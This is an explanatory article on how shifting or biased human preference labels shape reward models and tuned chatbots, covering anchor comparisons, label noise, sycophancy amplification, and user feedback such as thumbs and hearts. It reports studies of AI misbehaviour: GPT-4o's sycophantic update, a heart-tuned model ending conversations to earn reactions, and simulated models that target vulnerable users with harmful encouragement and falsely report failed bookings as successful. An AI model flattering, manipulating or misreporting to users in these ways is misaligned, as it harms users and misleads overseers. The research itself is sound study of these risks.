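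Labellers may prefer the new version because it is better, or because they have grown used to the model's style and started to like it. The company may also have revised its guidelines in week three to favour warmer answers, as Project Lily's guidelines reportedly keep changing. Because the date, the model version and possibly the guidelines changed together, we cannot tell from the labels alone which mattered.

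Within a session, a developer can shuffle the items to separate changes in the labeller from changes in the material. That doesn't work over six weeks, because the second version of the model doesn't exist in week one. Instead, the developer can keep the first version's answers and have labellers compare them with the human-written answers again in week six. Repeated comparisons like these, which use fixed pairs or pairs of a fixed kind, are called anchor comparisons. If the old answers win more or less often than before, the model cannot be the cause.

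| First version's win rate in week six | Shift in the labellers' standard | Improvement in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.41 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0 |

In all three rows, the second version wins 60% of its comparisons in week six. Without the anchors, the company would credit the model with the whole gain of 0.41 each time. The calculation assumes that the labellers' shift affects both versions equally. If they had come to like a feature that only the second version has, such as a closing summary, the anchors would not show that change.

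The company cannot use anchors alone to tell a change in taste from a change in the guidelines, since both affect how labellers judge the old answers. It could ask a few labellers to judge some anchors under the old guidelines, although people who have spent weeks applying the new ones may struggle to set them aside. It also needs to know who judged the anchors each time, because if half the team has left by week six, the win rate could change without anyone changing their mind.

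OpenAI used anchor comparisons to check for "labeler drift" in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), an earlier project that trained a model to write summaries people preferred. It found little drift. This result is more relevant to preference labels than the tweet studies are, because the labellers were comparing texts to train a model.

However, a summary is easier to judge by a fixed standard than most chatbot answers, because the labeller can check it against the original text. A company whose chatbot answers everything from legal questions to requests for jokes would need many kinds of anchors, and labellers could still drift on a kind of request that no anchor covered. A stable result for the team could also hide individual changes, if some labellers became stricter about missing details while others became more lenient.

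## How shifts in labels enter the reward model

When a labeller's judgement drifts, nothing in the stored preference labels records it, and training fits one set of scores to the whole collection. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work out what those scores would then represent. They give each answer a separate score for every state a labeller might be in, such as fresh or tired:

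P(A preferred to B in state s) = σ(r(x, A | s) − r(x, B | s))

Here r(x, y | s) is the score of answer y to prompt x for a labeller in state s. Developers rarely know which state produced which label, so the reward model learns the average of the preference probabilities across states, weighted by each state's share of the labels. If nearly all the labels come from one state, this average is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

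The paper proposes a hypothesis and an audit but doesn't measure any effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that labellers under prolonged strain favour answers that immediately validate a distressed user's feelings and delay practical advice. If so, tuned models might show an emotional signature. Nobody has tested for it, and most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators and safety labellers. The formula applies to any state that changes how people judge, so it doesn't depend on this hypothesis.

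Suppose A is a careful answer and B is a slick but careless one. A fresh labeller with a gap of 1 in favour of A chooses A 73% of the time, while a tired labeller with a gap of −0.5 chooses A 38% of the time.

| Share of labels from tired labellers | Labels favouring A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.22 |
| 80% | 45% | −0.21 |
| 100% | 38% | −0.50 |

The ranking reverses once tired labellers supply about 65% of the labels. Collecting a million more labels in the same 80–20 proportions would only make the estimate of −0.21 more precise. Testing the reward model on labels kept back from training would not expose the problem either, because those labels come from the same mixture. A model that scores the careless answer higher would predict 55% of them correctly, compared with 45% for a model that scores the careful answer higher.

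Whether −0.21 is a mistake depends on whose judgement the developer wants. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and that training on this preference can be defensible. They object when the choices vary with features that a model should not learn, such as the order of presentation. Tired labellers may still judge jokes well, but if they choose B because they have stopped checking facts, the average is a poor target.

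### Random errors

Changes of state do less harm when they are independent and balanced around a stable preference. Suppose a labeller's gap is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for reasons unrelated to the answers. They choose A 50% of the time in the first state and 88% in the second, or 69% overall, which gives a fitted gap of 0.80 instead of the average of 1. The reward model still scores A higher, and a developer can offset the lost precision by collecting more labels.

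To measure how fast wrong labels weaken the training signal, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs, then trained two small reward models on the result. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy on untouched test labels fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved at about 16% swapped for the model with 86 million parameters and at about 33% for the one with 2 billion. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1 would halve with 24% of labels swapped.

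Accuracy doesn't reveal the damage because it measures only which answer scores higher. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that randomly swapping labels barely affects a reward model's accuracy but lowers its confidence, which means smaller gaps between scores. Tuning uses the size of these gaps as well as the order of the scores. This may explain why *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), which simulated errors in summarising and dialogue tasks, found that results could be highly sensitive to the error rate.

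Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers, and scored its picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Every reward model still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement. The reward models also relied more on length, with the correlation between an answer's length and its score rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

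The effect of wrong labels on the reward model depends on which pairs are mislabelled. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller reward model disagreed with its counterpart trained on the original labels in 40% of test pairs. This was almost as high as the 44% disagreement after swapping half of all labels at random. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps led to only 23% disagreement. People seem to change their minds more often about close pairs, as the three-day retest hinted, but Wu's test exaggerates the effect because it reversed every close pair, whereas an undecided labeller would match the original label on about half of them by chance.

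Random swaps resemble careless clicking more than drift, but they remain a standard test. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for example, compares training methods with 20% and 40% of labels flipped. Wu motivates his swaps with an experiment in which 50 people chose between answers and were sometimes then shown the rejected answer as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the time. This suggests that labellers would seldom catch a recording error, but it doesn't show that such errors are common, because a normal labelling platform stores the choice the person made.

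The injected errors also add to any already in the data, so an experiment's "0% errors" condition almost certainly contains some. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed human labels that differed from a model's, 25% of them in Anthropic's data and 20% in a summarisation dataset. Direct preference optimisation then worked better on the altered labels than on the originals. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) likewise improved a reward model by reversing labels among the 20% of pairs with the weakest estimated preference. However, a label that differs from a model's isn't necessarily wrong, and labels that a model can predict may simply be easier to learn from.

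### Labels from the same session

A hundred labels from one session share a labeller, an hour and perhaps a bad mood, so they contain less independent information than a hundred labels from separate sessions. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per session and ρ measures how similar the errors within a session are, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With 10,000 labels from sessions of 100 and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the labels carry about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. The margin of error on a win rate near 50% grows from about 1 percentage point to 2.4.

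Longer sessions would barely help. If each labeller judged 200 pairs per session instead of 100, the 20,000 labels would be worth about 1,800 independent labels. Spreading them over twice as many sessions would make them worth about 3,400. These figures apply to a simple average such as a win rate, so they are only a rough guide for a reward model, which combines many different pairs.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the formula to groups of labellers who share a vendor and working conditions. With groups of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 people giving one label each counts as about 48 independent labellers. Nobody has measured ρ for preference labelling, so this example and the one with sessions are illustrations.

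Correlation between labels makes their average less certain but doesn't push it in a known direction. A bias that labellers share moves the average even when every label is independent.

### From a small gap to a large change

Tuning can enlarge a small error in the reward model. The ideal tuned model multiplies the starting odds between two answers by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards and β is the penalty strength. An error of Δr in the gap therefore multiplies the odds by a further e^(Δr/β). For an error of 0.5, that factor is about 148 when β is 0.1 and about 1.6 when β is 1.

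In the example of fresh and tired labellers, suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1. If all the labels came from fresh people, the ideal tuned model would be 22,000 times as likely to write the careful answer as the careless one. If half came from tired people, it would be about 9 times as likely. If 80% came from tired people, it would be about 8 times as likely to write the careless answer as the careful one, even though the careless answer was chosen in only 55% of the labels.

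A smaller shift can also matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a pair of responses, A and B, that would normally split labellers evenly. If a fifth of the labels come from people in a state that makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose A, A's overall share rises from 50% to 53%. The fitted reward gap is about 0.12, which at a β of 0.1 makes A more than three times as likely as B.

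Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, deliberately introduced a bias into preference data to test how it affects tuning. They signed every answer in a public dataset with a first name that published lists associate with a gender and a race. Sixty simulated labellers chose between the answers, with an average bias of about 1 each towards names associated with women and names associated with Black people. The two starting models used each group of names about equally often. After direct preference optimisation, the models gave 96% to 97% of the probability to women's names and about 99% to names associated with Black people.

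One group of 20 simulated labellers leaned the opposite way from the others on race, so the Black-coded name won about 67% of the time on pairs that differed only in the name. This two-to-one preference in the labels grew to between 70 and 110 to one in the tuned models.

This setting favours amplification because the bias was strong, constant over time, and concerned a feature that appeared in the same place in every answer. A labeller who loses patience with long answers during the afternoon would leave a weaker and less regular pattern in the labels.

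Ferrara and colleagues also trained on the real labels in MultiPref. When one answer was at least one and a half times as long as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. Tuning increased the average answer length from 289 to 385 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a small model and from 310 to 378 in a larger one. Some of this increase may be an improvement, because longer answers are sometimes better.

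Formatted answers won about as often as long ones did, but tuning hardly changed how often the models used formatting. In the small model, the share of formatted answers rose from 58% to 62%, which was within the margin of error. The tuned models had still learned the preference, since they predicted labels about 7 percentage points better on pairs that differed in formatting than on pairs that did not. The strength of a preference in the labels therefore doesn't reliably predict how much tuning will change a model's behaviour.

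Ferrara and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot separate a bias everyone shares from a real difference in quality. If every labeller gives long answers an undeserved bonus of 1, they choose exactly as unbiased labellers would if long answers really were better by 1. The labels do show how labellers differ from one another, so a developer could notice if one person's judgement drifted away from the rest, but not if the whole team's judgement drifted together.

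### When bias becomes sycophancy

Labellers who favour answers that agree with the user can make a tuned model more sycophantic, but they don't always. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and sort the starting model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. In the ideal tuned model, agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than correcting ones. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the strength of optimisation, so their β is the inverse of the penalty used here.)

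With a strong penalty, this amounts to comparing the average scores of the two groups. With a weak penalty, a few exceptional answers can decide the outcome. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0.5 and 10% score 2. Agreeing answers have the lower average score, 0.65, and tuning with a β of 1 makes them rarer. With a β of 0.1, the few answers that score 2 outweigh all the others, and tuning makes agreement far more common. The same labels and reward model can therefore make agreement more or less common, depending on how strong a penalty the developer uses.

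The effect of tuning also depends on how often the starting model makes the mistake. If agreeing answers all score 0.5 higher than correcting ones and β is 0.1, a model that initially agrees with a false belief 20% of the time will agree 97% of the time after tuning. A model that initially agrees once in 10,000 answers will reach only 1.5%.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the scores back to the labels. What matters is how people judge mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each mixed pair, take the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer:

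log-odds = ln(P / (1 − P))

If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the reward model favours agreement on average when the mean of these log-odds is above zero. Otherwise, the mean must outweigh the model's errors in predicting people's choices.

Agreement can win most comparisons and still score lower than correction on average. Suppose people prefer agreement by 55% to 45% in nine mixed pairs and reject it by 95% to 5% in a tenth. In log-odds, the nine wins contribute 0.20 each and the loss contributes −2.94, so the mean is about −0.11, which favours correction. Labellers who sometimes reward flattery can therefore still produce a reward model that discourages it, as long as they reject the worst cases firmly.

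Labellers might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If shared beliefs are an important cause, people who judge answers to their own prompts should show the most bias, since they hold the belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that their labels lead to more sycophantic models than labels from independent judges. This conjecture is still untested, but it is directly relevant to Schulman's question. Thumbs ratings, including those OpenAI used for its GPT-4o update, come from people who wrote the prompts.

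To examine the link between the reward model and behaviour, they added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each, and scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers and return the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

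The experiments are good evidence that a bias in the reward model's scores predicts which way behaviour will change. They are weaker evidence about labellers, because they did not vary or measure human bias. A reward model might also give a wrong answer a higher score because it fails to detect the error.

### Errors that follow a pattern

A labeller can be accurate overall and still introduce a large bias. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates two annotators labelling cases as positive or negative. One reverses 15% of labels at random. The other is right about 94% of the time, but misses 30% of the positive cases in one group and only 3% in the other. Suppose half the cases in each group are positive and the second annotator makes no other mistakes. The first annotator still finds 50% positive in both groups, while the second finds 35% in one and 48.5% in the other, even though the true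 rates are equal. In preference data, the equivalent would be a labeller who judges most pairs well but consistently misjudges one kind of answer.

Some consistent shifts may be fairly harmless. For example, labellers may start saying "much better" where they used to say "slightly better", without changing which answer they choose. Reducing each label to a win or loss removes this shift. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Preferences*, 2026) keep the grades and have the reward model learn how large a score gap each grade represents. If everyone uses "much better" more freely, training can lower the gap required for it without changing the scores. But if only the later labels change, one set of thresholds has to fit two different uses of the scale.

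A change in which answer people choose is harder for a model to learn. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, simulated such a change by labelling data with one reward model before a set date and another after it. They varied the date and the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagreed, from half to all, and tested whether a tuned model had learned the newer preferences. In this and a similar experiment, ordinary direct preference optimisation was up to 20 percentage points less accurate than a version that gave recent labels more weight. The difference was greatest when most labels were reversed and the switch came late, because most of the data still reflected the old preferences.

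Gradual changes also caused errors. In one test, the labels moved slowly from the opinions of Americans in an international survey to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Models trained the ordinary way predicted the final preferences about 55% of the time, compared with over 60% for those trained with more weight on recent labels.

These shifts are much larger than any drift researchers have measured in preference labellers. Son and colleagues found that ordinary training did about as well as their own method when the two reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer. A modest drift might therefore reduce overall accuracy only slightly, although it could still matter for the kind of answer it favours.

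## What happens to tuned models when the source changes

OpenAI and Meta have both tuned chatbots on user feedback alongside their existing reward signals, so the results depend on how much weight that feedback received as well as on who gave it.

### Thumbs ratings in the GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing the update. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of the changes was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

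OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The company believes that the changes in this update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI does not identify that signal, so it is unclear whether it came from paid labels.

The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, the thumbs signal reduces that lead by 0.3, and the memory change and fresher data reduce it by 0.15 each. The candid answer stays ahead after any one or two of these changes. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, and the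 result can't be attributed to any single change.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days earlier, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the later account, OpenAI says only that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and likely amplified the shift. Training the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would show how much they contributed, but OpenAI reports no such test.

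Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, though none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers were concerned about the change in tone, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

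The user test was a poor check on the training. OpenAI's user tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings would tend to do well even if people were rewarding flattery. The expert testers applied a different standard because they knew OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy. Their unease and the users' approval allow a rough comparison of how the two groups judged the same model, although OpenAI gives no figures for either. Users may also have helped to reveal the problem, since OpenAI monitored their feedback, among other signals, in the two days after the release.

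### More weight on users' hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to the Love reaction, a heart that users can attach to an answer. They tested all three on users of the Meta AI chatbot. About one answer in a thousand receives a Love reaction.

They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week. Users who gave hearts at a rate 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already enjoy a chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

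The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers, a tenth of them with hearts, to estimate how likely an answer was to receive one. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, including the many that users presumably liked but did not react to. Even so, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score on the same 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts. However, it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes marked down appropriate refusals.

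Two other reward models, which Meta had trained on annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and set the weight on hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

| Result | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate among users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
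| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At the highest weight, hearts rose from about 1,000 to about 1,280 per million answers, which chance is unlikely to explain. The smaller increase of 9.7% is less certain. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many, and a design effect of only 1.2 would make that increase statistically insignificant at the 5% level.

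The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score mean little because only differences between scores matter. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time after a fall of 0.25, and about 52% of the time after a fall of 0.07. Users therefore gave more hearts to a model whose answers the annotators would probably have liked slightly less.

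The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Answer length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. At the highest weight, the model also began to end conversations for no reason, and in one exchange it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. In the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often give hearts at the end of a conversation.

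Goodbyes alone cannot account for the extra hearts. If they kept earning hearts at twice the average rate, increasing their share of answers from 0.72% to 2.8% would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. Shorter conversations could have a larger effect. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. If a user gives one heart at the end of a conversation, cutting that conversation from ten answers to eight raises the number of hearts per answer by 25%, even though the user still gives only one.

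Han and colleagues considered the weight of 0.1 a healthy balance. They also suggested rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which would allow a goodbye at the natural end of a conversation but discourage one in the middle.

### Gains from users' conversations

Users can explain what was wrong with an answer in a typed reply, but not by clicking a heart or a thumb. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used such replies from WildChat to train Llama 3.1 8B, and report some of the clearest gains from user feedback.

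The first method used messages in which a user complained or clarified a request. The model rewrote its previous answer in response, and the rewrite became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. In the second method, a language model summarised each user's tastes from past conversations, and a reward model used this summary to pick the best and worst of 64 new answers. Both methods trained the model by direct preference optimisation.

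OpenAI's o3 model evaluated the trained models by comparing their answers with ChatGPT's original answers and judging which the user would prefer.

| Training | Win rate against ChatGPT's original answers |
|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's complaint | 46.3% |
| Rewrites made with the user's complaint | 52.0% |
| Reward model without a summary of the user | 47.9% |
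| Reward model with a summary of the user | 51.3% |

The second and third rows can be compared to estimate the effect of the users' complaints, because the training was otherwise similar. Training on rewrites that used the complaint gained 19.5 percentage points, while training without it gained 13.8, so the complaint accounts for about 5.7 points. Most of the improvement came from further training on answers to real requests.

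Ten people also compared 50 answers each, and preferred the two trained models to the original Llama model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. Like many paid labellers, they were judging answers to requests that other people had written. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard instruction-following test that includes no user histories, the starting model scored 20.9%. The second method scored 77.0% without user summaries and 77.9% with them, so the summaries added very little there.

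The gains also depended on filtering. Jin and colleagues used a reward model trained on other preferences to discard rewrites that scored lower than the original answer, and removed other low-quality examples. Without this filtering, training on the rewrites prompted by users' complaints gained 2.5 points on the user-based test instead of about 23.

Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they used complaints from the same source, perhaps partly because they trained models to imitate the improved answers. Jin and colleagues trained on the contrast between better and worse answers, and found that imitation worked less well.

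The training pairs also contain a mismatch. WildChat's users had complained about ChatGPT's answers, but Jin and colleagues replaced those answers with new ones from Llama before making the rewrites. A complaint about missing statistics may not fit an answer that already contains them.

In a further experiment, learning from corrections in a conversation raised a model's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The corrections came from simulated users, who pointed out which step in a mathematical solution was wrong using labels that human annotators had already supplied. The experiment therefore does not show that ordinary users could spot the errors.

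### Users who reward harm

Averages over many users can hide what a model does to a few of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Language models played the users and rated Llama 3 8B's answers. The researchers trained Llama on those ratings with KTO, collected new ratings on the updated model's answers, and repeated the process.

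At first, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded some kind of harm. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and to agree with extreme political views. It also learned to say that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because the user could not see the failure and gave better ratings when the model didn't mention it.

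In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users vulnerable. Descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% were independent and rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users but kept advising the others properly. It identified the vulnerable group even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

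Even a group this small can matter. Suppose vulnerable users approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and sound advice 30% of the time, while other users approve of harmful encouragement 10% of the time and sound advice 80% of the time.

| What the model does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Advises everyone soundly | 79.0% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable 2% | 80.2% |

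A model scores highest by giving everyone sound advice, unless it can tell the groups apart, in which case it scores slightly higher by treating them differently. A developer who watched only the overall approval rate would see it rise by 1.2 points and might take this for an ordinary improvement.

Williams and colleagues added preference labels about helpfulness and safety to the training data, including labels from Anthropic's crowdworkers. The added labels did little to protect vulnerable users, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them.

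Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the changes. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores matched those of the original. OpenAI could perhaps have caught the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update by testing for it directly, but a general test may not include the cues that trigger targeted harm.

The simulation can't show how common such users are, because the researchers decided in advance what each group would reward. Real users rate few answers, and those at greatest risk may rate none. Some may object once they have seen the consequences. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters even if only a small minority gives this kind of feedback, but the size of the effect in a real product would depend on how often those people rate answers and how easily the model can recognise them.

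Paid labellers can reward bad answers too. A study by Wen and colleagues, which Williams and colleagues discuss, found that training on human feedback could teach models to convince people that wrong answers were right. But a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. Annotators who hold their own conversations with the model, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, give it more information about themselves.

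### Training on one source and testing on another

Suppose users and paid labellers judged the same pairs of answers, as in a test of Schulman's question. Researchers could then train a reward model on each group's labels, starting from the same language model, and test both on new choices by both groups. They might find the following:

| Training labels | Accuracy on users' choices | Accuracy on labellers' choices |
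|---|---|---|
| Users' | 66% | 70% |
| Paid labellers' | 63% | 74% |

Both reward models predict labellers' choices better than users', but this may only mean that labellers are more consistent. The differences within each column are more informative. On each group, the model trained on that group's data beats the other by three or four points, which suggests that the groups have somewhat different preferences. OpenAI made a similar comparison using held-out InstructGPT labellers, but all the groups were paid. Published tests that compare users and paid labellers on matched pairs are hard to find.

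Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran a less controlled test in *WildReward*. They trained a reward model on users' follow-up messages in WildChat and tested it on benchmarks that developers normally use for reward models trained on preference pairs. A language model sorted each message into one of five levels of satisfaction, from explicit rejection to explicit praise. They discarded the neutral cases, which left about 186,000 answers graded from 1 to 4.

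The reward model estimates the probability that an answer's grade, y, exceeds each of the first three levels. Its score is the expected grade:

score = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

For example, if those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. The table compares the larger of their two reward models with eight others, which they say are typically trained on large sets of preference pairs.

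| Benchmark | Trained on users' messages | Range of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 84.8–95.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard portion | 69.7% | 42.1–62.8% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 59.2–64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 60.6–64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 59.7–70.2% |

Users' messages clearly contain preferences that carry over to other data. The reward model did especially well on the hard portion of RM-Bench, where it had to choose the factual answer despite misleading differences in style. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because users complain about long answers that are wrong. But their reward model was built on Qwen3, a newer language model than the other reward models used, and Qwen3's greater knowledge could also explain the result. They also used the reward model in further training, and report improvements in mathematics, instruction-following and creative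 writing.

The reward model that Meta trained on hearts was poor at recognising factual errors, although its labels came from users too. Users mostly give hearts for warmth at the end of a chat, while they may use a follow-up message to point out a mistake. The kind of feedback people can give may therefore matter as much as whether they are users or employees.

Even typed feedback can be interpreted in different ways. Peng and colleagues found explicit feedback in 18% of follow-up messages in a WildChat sample. Jin and colleagues' classification implies about 38% for the same collection, and Liu and colleagues found it in more than half of the messages they labelled by hand. Their definitions differ and sometimes conflict. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as a sign of satisfaction, whereas Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative feedback.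 The same message could therefore raise an answer's score in one dataset and lower it in another.

A few labels can also make a large difference. Users sometimes object when a model correctly refuses a request, so Peng and colleagues had a language model find and correct about 572 such cases, or 0.3% of the dataset. The corrections raised the rate at which their smaller reward model preferred an appropriate refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%, but lowered its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer was the right choice, from 97.0% to 72.0%. Liu and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of WildChat's answers were refusals, so a reward model has few examples from which to learn when a refusal is appropriate.

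Han and colleagues isolated one difference between the sources, the form of feedback. They took pairs of answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers had compared, kept one answer from each pair, and labelled it only as chosen or rejected. A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate at ranking than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels can therefore teach a reward model to compare answers. But in this test every answer had a label, whereas real users choose which answers to rate.

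Two other experiments varied the number of people who contributed data. Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size and got better reward models when ten times as many users had contributed. Jin and colleagues got better results with data from 1,268 users than with a similar amount from 10. Having more users could be an advantage over a small team of contractors, although a company could also hire more contractors. More users bring a wider range of requests, so neither experiment shows whether the benefit came from varied judgements or varied prompts.

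### What changed besides the people

None of the studies changes only who gives the labels. The table lists the main ways the user feedback in each study differs from the paid labels or conventional preference data it might be compared with.

| Case | Prompts | People and instructions | Amount of data | Form of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Not disclosed | ChatGPT users without guidelines; source of the primary signal not disclosed | Not disclosed | Thumbs added to other signals |
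| Hearts on Meta AI | Separate sets for each reward | Users without guidelines; trained annotators | One million answers for hearts; no matched total for annotators | Heart or no heart; choices between pairs |
| Rewrites from WildChat | The same kind of real requests in the main comparisons | Users without guidelines; no group of paid labellers | No matched set of paid labels | Complaints that a model turned into pairs |
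| Reward model from WildChat | Users' conversations; various other collections | Users without guidelines; varied sources of preference pairs | About 186,000 answers; other totals vary | Messages that a model graded; preference pairs |
| Simulated users | Conversations that a model invented | Models with instructions on how to react; no group of paid labellers | About 128,000 starting prompts | Positive or negative ratings |

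These differences could favour either source. People ask chatbots for comfort more often in daily life than in annotation tasks, so a model trained on their feedback might become warmer even if users and labellers would judge every answer identically. Guidelines could make paid labels more consistent, but they could also lead labellers to reward caution that users dislike. A larger dataset or a newer base model could make up for worse labels. If all of these change together, we can't conclude that the tuned model that performs better was trained on labels from better judges.

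The accounts from OpenAI and Meta come closest to normal use, but they omit the most detail. Both date from 2025, and companies may now combine their signals differently. The studies of WildChat are easier to examine, but WildChat's users may differ from people who use a paid assistant at work.

Even if researchers matched the prompts, answers, instructions, number of labels and form of feedback, they would still have to decide how to judge the tuned models. The version of Meta AI with the most weight on hearts ranked first of the three by users' hearts and last by a reward model trained on annotators' preferences. A developer of a companion app might accept that trade-off, but a developer of a medical assistant would need to know whether the answers were correct, and neither hearts nor annotators' general preferences can guarantee that.

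## How shifts can be measured and corrected

A developer who suspects that judgements are shifting can build checks into the labelling, such as repeating an item without telling the labeller. Most of these checks have to be set up before the work starts, because they can't be added to a session that has ended.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden repeats within a session | Careless choices and a standard that moves during the sitting | Changes that appear only on another day |
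| Hidden repeats between sessions | Unstable preferences and drift over days or weeks | The cause of a change, and a poor rule that someone applies consistently |
| Anchor comparisons | A shift in the team's standard while the models also change | Shifts on kinds of answer that no anchor covers |
| Random item order | Effects of position, once the developer also records position | A shift that coincides with a new model or guideline |
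| Logs of position and breaks | When in a session judgements change | Why they change |

Hidden repeats can reveal drift only if enough judgements change. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, one annotator gave 61 of 80 repeated passages the same label as before, and the other did so for 67. Of the first annotator's 19 changes, three moved a passage into the "annoying" category and four moved one out. That is no sign of drift, but with only seven such changes, the result would have been statistically significant only if all seven had gone in the same direction, so the test could easily have missed a moderate drift.

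The second annotator labelled 5.6% of passages from recent papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. Repeating 40 of those passages across batches would barely have helped to explain the rise, since they would yield only about two "annoying" labels at the old rate and four at the new one.

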